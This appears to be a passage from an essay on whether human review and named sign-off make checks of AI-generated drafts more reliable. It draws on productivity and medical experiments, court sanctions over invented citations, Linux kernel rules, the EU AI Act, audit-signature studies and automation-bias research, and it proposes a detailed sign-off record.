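Even a reviewer who changes a draft may not improve it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave most of them access to one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it averaged 4.34.

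Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The strongest models scored above six, but people who used them scored only about 4.35, roughly the same as people who used weak ones. Merali concludes that people improve the work of weak models but "actively degrade" the work of strong ones.

The comparison does not establish that editing was the cause. Merali gave participants a chatbot rather than a finished draft to edit, so some may have asked it vague questions, left out part of the task or ignored a good answer. They earned $15 for any acceptable piece of work and another $15 for a grade of five or more, so some may have settled for the basic payment. The grades also measured overall quality, so a polished report with one false figure could still score well.

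Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which much of the benefit of using language models was lost before anyone edited their output. Given written descriptions of ten medical situations, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Among 1,298 members of the public, those who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The loss occurred as people described the problem to the model and decided what to take from its replies.

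People do not always hold a strong model back. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, in which a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised the grades of the translators' work by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators can compare every sentence with the original text, which may be why better models led to better work, though the experiment did not test this.

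More editing doesn't necessarily mean better review. A reviewer who rewrites an accurate sentence from memory can introduce an error that nobody will check. It would be safer to let reviewers change a factual claim only when they can cite a source showing it is wrong or incomplete, and to treat style edits as a separate job.

### Conditions under which reviewers find errors

The nursing research is the best reason for reviewers to form their own view first. For an important claim in a brief, a reviewer would write down the legal question, read the cited case, note what it decides, and only then read the sentence in the draft. Doing this for every claim would take nearly as long as drafting by hand, so it makes most sense for the few that a decision depends on.

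A reviewer who forms a view first may still abandon it. The physicians in the skin study had all committed to an answer, yet they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases in which the AI system was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, so the order may matter less when the advice is mostly good, and forming a view first should help most when the advice is wrong.

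Placing the source beside the claim helps only if the reviewer checks whether the passage proves the claim, not just whether it concerns the same subject. A form could require the reviewer to copy out the words that prove the claim. If the physicians had had to do this, they might have noticed that some of the cited passages contained no such words.

Knowledge of the subject helps people resist wrong answers, as the mammogram results show, and may also determine whether they need the AI at all. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. The people who benefit most from a draft may therefore be the least able to spot its errors, which is a reason not to rely on them to review it.

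Review is also easier when the reviewer witnessed what the draft describes. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who approves such a note has usually held the conversation it records, and so has done the work even though a machine wrote the text, whereas a partner who approves an AI-written brief may have read none of the cases. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot in clinical notes, despite the result with patient messages.

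No experiment described here compares people who have done the work with people who have only received the result, although this subject depends on that comparison. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately had nobody write without AI, and Lijo tested only AI reviewers.

A suitable experiment could randomly assign lawyers or analysts to three groups. One group would research and write its own short report from a set of sources, another would only read the same sources, and the third would do neither. Everyone would then review the same AI draft on the subject, with the sources at hand and the same time limit. The draft would contain planted errors of each main kind, from invented sources to omissions, but some participants would instead receive a sound draft so that the researchers could count false alarms.

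If the writers caught many more errors than the readers, that would suggest that writing itself helps people find errors. If writers and readers did equally well and the third group did badly, an organisation could restore most of the built-in check by having reviewers read the sources before they saw the draft. Each group would need to review about 170 planted errors to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 50% and 65%, and somewhat more because one person's results are not independent of each other. With ten errors in each faulty draft, this would take around 20 or 30 people per group, which a large law firm could recruit from its own staff.

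## Does a named sign-off make the check better?

A named sign-off can establish who is responsible for an error that gets through, and it can make someone check more carefully before the draft goes out. People who propose one usually hope for both. The effect on responsibility is easy to see, because courts fine lawyers whose names are on bad filings. The effect on checking is much less certain, and most of the evidence for it comes from accounting and flight simulators.

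A Mississippi dispute over legal fees shows that a lawyer's signature on a filing doesn't mean the lawyer checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi (2026) found six citations to nonexistent cases in three filings from both sides. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had prepared the filings with AI, and a local lawyer's signature appeared next to the drafter's. None of the four had checked the citations. Judge Sharion Aycock held that all of them had broken the rule on signatures. She fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each, and removed all four from the case.

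The signatures determined who would pay, but they had not led anyone to open a source. After the court raised the problem, Shauncey Ridgeway, one of the local lawyers, had every citation in her client's filings checked, and the check found more errors, including a fake quotation. She could have arranged the same check before signing. Her co-counsel, Kathleen Wilson, apologised to the court in January 2026, then in March filed two documents containing invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

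### The Linux kernel

Each change to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a line reading "Signed-off-by" and a person's name. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add this line. Only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The person who submits AI-generated code must also review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

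The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works or whether anyone has read it. Kernel developers use a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for that. Christian Brauner, who wrote a July 2026 change to the AI rules, and Jonathan Corbet, who handled it for the documentation, both signed it off, and three other developers added their names as reviewers. A reader can see who answers for the change and who says they examined it. But the submitter's own review of AI code leaves no separate record, so the sign-off looks the same whether the submitter spent an hour on that review or skipped it.

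Kernel contributors also no longer have to add a line disclosing the use of AI. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 required an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. In the July change, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026) shortened this to "LLM", on the grounds that naming products gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. In October, according to an account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), kernel developers agreed to drop the tag and put the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described this as a proposal in mid-October, but by early November the documentation no longer mentioned the tag.

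LPAR, a critical blog, objects that when someone finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced it. The same human is responsible for the defect either way, but this difficulty makes it harder to find out whether human sign-off works as well on AI code as on other code.

### Reviewed text under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and "a natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for it. A legal person can be a company, so the exemption does not require any individual to put their name to the text.

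*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, explains how a publisher can show that it qualifies. A European Commission Q&A with the same title describes the June 2026 code as voluntary. Under Commitment 4 of the code, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other organisations that sign the code must have a policy for review before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the staff and procedures that make the review adequate. These organisations must also publish the contact details.

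They do not have to document individual reviews. Commitment 4 also doesn't specify how much of a text a reviewer must read, or whether anyone must open the text's sources. The Commission left the legal meaning of the article's terms and exemptions to separate guidelines.

Suppose a trade association publishes 50 AI-written articles a week on public health, and its policy names the association as the responsible party and two editors as reviewers. If one article contains an invented quotation from a minister, a regulator will know whom to contact but may find no record of whether either editor opened that article. Requiring a record for every article would burden small publishers, which is presumably why the code doesn't do so. But without one, a publisher can qualify for the exemption by having a review process, and the regulator has no way to confirm that the process covered a particular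 article.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denied

Companies can require sign-off even when no law does. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done so after a series of outages in its online shop. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, the newspaper cited an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about new safeguards to be introduced at a meeting. These reportedly included a requirement for more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors.

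Amazon, however, said the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported the requirement as already in force and did not include the denial. Both accounts could be accurate if managers planned the rule and then dropped it, though neither side has said this happened.

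Even if the rule did exist, nobody has published figures on whether it reduced outages. The rule would have added a name and also given the code to a more experienced reader, so if fewer faults had got through, the reader's experience might have been the reason. Senior engineers would also have needed time for the extra reviews, or the rule would have used up their review capacity.

### Auditors who sign in their own name

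The closest thing to a test of named sign-off in ordinary work comes from auditing. An audit firm examines a company's accounts, and one of its partners leads the job. British audit reports used to be signed only in the firm's name. In 2009, to comply with a European directive, Britain began requiring the lead partner to sign in their own name as well.

Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits before and after the change. They could not count the errors that auditors had missed, so they looked for indirect signs. Abnormal accruals became smaller. These are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would normally explain, and they can mean that managers have made profits look better than they were. Companies also became less likely to report profits that just reached a target, and auditors qualified their reports (stated a reservation about the accounts) more often. Audit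 fees rose too.

These results are consistent with partners becoming more careful. However, the rule took effect during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons for caution, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the signature. The higher fees also suggest how a name might work. A partner who expects to be held personally responsible can assign more staff to an audit, or spend longer on it, and charge the client for the extra work. Someone signing an AI draft at the end of the day usually can't add staff or time.

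Studies of similar rules in other countries found less evidence of benefit. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that a personal signature improved audit quality in the Netherlands. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the lead partner in a public filing, though the partner does not personally sign the report. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) measured the affected audits against several comparison groups and found little evidence that quality or fees changed.

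The American result is a better guide to the effect of the name alone, because comparison groups help to remove the effects of other changes that year. But it doesn't prove that names never matter. American partners already faced inspections, lawsuits and their own firm's reviews, so being named in a public database may have added little pressure. Naming someone could make a larger difference in an office where nobody has been responsible for checking AI drafts. The audit studies also used indirect measures, which could miss a modest improvement.

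### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested more directly whether accountability makes people check a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action. The students could check its advice against instruments that were always right. The researchers told some students they would have to explain their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Students accountable for other aspects of the task, such as speed, did not show a similar improvement.

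A manager who praises the signer for getting the briefing out on time makes them answerable for the deadline, when they should be answerable for checking the sources. The signer's name is on the briefing either way, but whoever receives it will ask whether it was on time and not whether the sources were checked.

The effect did not appear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had given 25 experienced airline pilots a similar problem in a simulator, and imposing accountability on them did not reduce their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may improve checking, or careful pilots may just be more likely to describe themselves as responsible. Twenty-five pilots may also have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

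In a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) offer a reason why the results differ. People think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience. That audience should care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, and people should not know which answer it prefers. If they do know, they tend to give that answer. If they learn that they are accountable only after making up their minds, they tend to look for ways to defend themselves.

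Most sign-offs fail these conditions. The signer often joins at the end, when colleagues have finished the draft and clearly want approval. To improve this, an organisation could name the signer before anyone starts the draft, and have someone outside the team ask afterwards how the signer checked it. They should ask this after some sound drafts as well as some bad ones, because a signer who was questioned only when something had gone wrong would learn to prepare excuses.

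There is little evidence that signing by itself makes a check better. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom, and government agencies adopted the idea. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included the original researchers, found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a close replication with 1,235. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. These studies concerned honesty and the position of a signature, so they do not show that signing is useless, but they are a reason to doubt the assumption that signing by itself changes behaviour.

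None of these experiments involved a person reviewing text from a language model. An organisation that already plants errors in drafts could run such an experiment with little extra effort. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its reviewers that their names will appear on the finished work, and give both halves the same drafts and the same time. Each half would have to review somewhat more than 350 planted errors for the experiment to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 60% and 70%. If the named reviewers did no better, the organisation could still keep the names so that it knows whom to ask about a mistake.

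### Course notes checked by a tutor

A named sign-off on an AI draft also affects its readers. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where one exam gives 50 marks each to microeconomics and macroeconomics. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer used an AI system to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides. A tutor the students knew checked everything against the course documents. Where the results were vague or did not fit, she rewrote the instructions to the AI or regenerated sections. The material carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified", and the verification note included her name.

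Nobody received such material for microeconomics, or for either half the year before. Dang and Nguyen could therefore use the marks of 85 students in each year to measure how the gap between the two halves changed.

| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI material) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics (verified AI material in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

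The difference between the two changes is 2.34 marks in favour of the verified material. More than two-thirds of it comes from the fall in microeconomics, and the rise in macroeconomics was too small to distinguish from chance. Dang and Nguyen describe the result as protection from a decline. The average difference is also sensitive to a few low-scoring students. Without the three who had the lowest macroeconomics marks in the first year, it fell to 1.88, and without the lowest eight it fell to 1.41, which could easily be chance.

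A second result was more robust. The share of students scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class mark, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in macroeconomics and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in microeconomics. The difference between these changes, about 25 percentage points, remained when Dang and Nguyen excluded the weakest students. But the study cannot rule out that students shifted revision time between the two halves of the course because one half had new resources.

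It also cannot isolate the effect of the name. No group received the same material unchecked or with an anonymous label. The students may have benefited from extra podcasts, practice questions, the corrections or knowing who had made the corrections. No one measured whether the tutor checked more carefully because students would see who she was.

The interviews are more informative about names. Among the 36 students who gave feedback, one said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the graduate teaching assistant who had checked the material. Another had been listening for mistakes and relaxed on seeing the label. A third became more critical and asked deeper questions. Relaxing may be useful for a student, since somebody who knows the subject has already looked for errors, but it is useful for a board member who sees a director's name on a briefing only if the director checked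 it.

The tutor estimated that producing and verifying the material took only about 30 minutes a week, or two and a half hours over five weeks. Dang and Nguyen warn that people can keep trusting a label after the check behind it has become cursory, for example when the volume of material grows faster than the time for checking. They recommend recording who checked what, and when.

### Signing without reading

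American mortgage companies kept producing signed statements on a huge scale without the checks that the signatures were supposed to certify. In many states, a lender that wanted to repossess a home had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement about the debt by someone with personal knowledge of it. In 2010 it became public that employees had been signing these in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without personally knowing that what they stated was true. That is about one a minute in a month of 21 eight-hour days.

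Every foreclosure affidavit had a name on it, and the signer risked prosecution for a false oath, a heavier threat than most offices could make. Signers still did not check the affidavits, because the companies had organised the work so that they couldn't. Several large lenders suspended foreclosures, and in 2012 five mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The signatures helped to establish what had gone wrong, but only after homeowners' lawyers had questioned signers under oath about how they worked.

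Local lawyers in AI cases show the same problem on a smaller scale. American courts usually require a lawyer from another state to work with a member of the local bar, who is supposed to supervise. In *Withers*, the city's local lawyer, Mark McClinton, had let his out-of-state colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had not read. He did not know that she was filing the two documents containing invented cases, although the court's system automatically notified him when she did. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp".

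Courts disagree on how heavily to penalize a lawyer for a signature of this kind. In the Delaware federal ruling of November 2026, the local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute paid nothing, while Law360 reports $3,000 sanctions against his two colleagues. In March, a magistrate judge in Oregon ordered a local lawyer, Murphy, to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Murphy must also attach the opinion to any future request to bring in an out-of-state lawyer there.

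The Delaware judge's leniency seems fair to the lawyer, who had little time to check anything and did not make excuses. But it does less to protect the next client, because if a brief's late arrival reduces the penalty, an out-of-state firm has less reason to send it early and its local colleague has less reason to insist on that. The Oregon penalty encourages both to plan ahead, though it may also lead careful local lawyers to refuse such work or charge more for it.

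### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish argues that organisations often blame the person nearest to a failure even when that person had little control over it. She compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the machine and the company that built it.

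One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had power. Nothing on the panel showed its position directly. The operators then made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. Investigators criticised the equipment and the training, but the story of operator error was easier to tell. Elish argues that the operators were formally in charge of a system that did not give them the information they needed to control it.

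A signer can be in a similar position. Suppose a manager gives an analyst a 60-page AI-written report, wants it signed within an hour, and has never accepted a refusal. With so little time, no list of sources and no real choice about signing, her sign-off doesn't make an error any less likely. But if a figure turns out to be wrong, the company can shift the blame to her by showing that a qualified person approved the report, while the manager appears nowhere in the record.

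The strongest reply is that people who will be blamed for errors can use that to gain control over the work. A lawyer who knows that a bad citation may cost thousands of dollars can demand to see drafts two days early and turn down colleagues who refuse. This works for people with some bargaining power. Ridgeway and McClinton could have opened the cases or declined to sign, so they were not crumple zones in Elish's sense, even though neither had used AI. A junior employee who would lose her job for refusing can't use the risk of blame to make such demands.

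Elish's argument also partly supports the European rule that a company can be the responsible party. The company sets the deadlines and decides how many reviewers to employ, so it can fix the causes of a bad review. But if only the company is responsible, each employee may assume that someone else read the draft. An organisation can avoid both problems by recording the names of both the signer and the manager who decided how much time the check would get.

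### A sign-off record for a briefing with 40 citations

A sign-off would be more useful if the signer recorded what the approval covers, because a signature alone shows only that somebody approved the document. Suppose a charity's board has to decide whether to fund a housing programme, and an AI system writes a briefing with 40 citations, of which 12 support the recommendation and 28 are background. A policy analyst who did not work on the draft reviews it, and the head of policy signs.

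| Entry | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Checked by software | All 40 sources exist, and every quotation matches its source |
| Read by the reviewer | The 12 citations behind the recommendation, and seven chosen at random from the other 28, with the supporting words copied out for each |
| Read by the signer | The three citations that matter most to the decision |
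| Not read by anyone | The other 21, listed by number |
| Search for omissions | The reviewer looked for evaluations that found no benefit, and the briefing now mentions the one that turned up |
| Errors found | One wrong cost figure among the 12, which the reviewer corrected and checked again; none in the random sample |
| Time spent | Reviewer four hours, signer 30 minutes |
| Power to refuse | The signer can send the briefing back. Only the chief executive can overrule that, and must then sign in place of the head of policy |
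| Validity | Version 7 only |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, so the fingerprint prevents arguments about which draft the signer saw.

The reviewer spent four hours on the check, with ten minutes for each of the 19 citations, 20 minutes for reading the software's report and 30 minutes for searching for omissions. Opening the other 21 citations would have taken another three and a half hours. If eight of the 28 background citations misrepresented their sources, a random sample of seven would still miss all eight about 6.5% of the time, so the clean sample cannot rule out eight bad citations at 95% confidence. The record shows which citations the reviewer chose not to open, so a board member who wants to rely on citation 31 can see that nobody has read its source and ask for someone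 to do so.

People rarely admit in a sign-off what remains unchecked, but Linux kernel developers already ask for something similar. In the kernel documentation, they tell AI assistants that fix bugs to state explicitly if they could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. Recording what was left unchecked also protects the signer of the briefing. If an error turns up in one of the 21 unread sources, nobody can claim that the signer vouched for it, and the question is whether the charity should have paid for more checking.

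Anyone who overrules the signer also needs to put their name to the decision. If the chief executive wants to send out the briefing over the head of policy's objection, the rule makes the chief executive answerable for it. The head of policy then has no reason to give way just to avoid an argument, and cannot be made to take the blame for someone else's decision.

The last entry deals with late changes. For example, the head of policy might approve version 7 at three o'clock, and at half past five a colleague might ask the AI system for a stronger opening paragraph, which adds a 41st citation. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the system marks version 8 as unapproved. The reviewer compares the two versions, opens the new source, and checks whether the new paragraph claims more than the old evidence supports. This might take 20 minutes, because the earlier checks still hold for the unchanged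 text. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer made late additions after his paralegal had verified the earlier draft. Under a rule like this, both of them would have seen that nobody had checked the new text.

Having every change cancel the approval is simpler than exempting minor edits, because somebody would have to decide which edits are minor, and even moving a decimal point can change the meaning. When the comparison shows only a corrected spelling, the signer can renew the approval in a minute. The inconvenience also discourages people from tinkering with a document after approval.

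A dishonest or exhausted signer can still fill in the form without doing the work, as the people who signed the foreclosure affidavits did. But a detailed record is easier to test than a signature. Each month, someone outside the team could pick a few records, choose two citations from each that the reviewer claims to have read, and compare the copied words with the sources. The review software should record the review times where possible, because people tend to round their own estimates up. Anyone who adds up those times across a department would quickly notice a signer who approves a document every minute.
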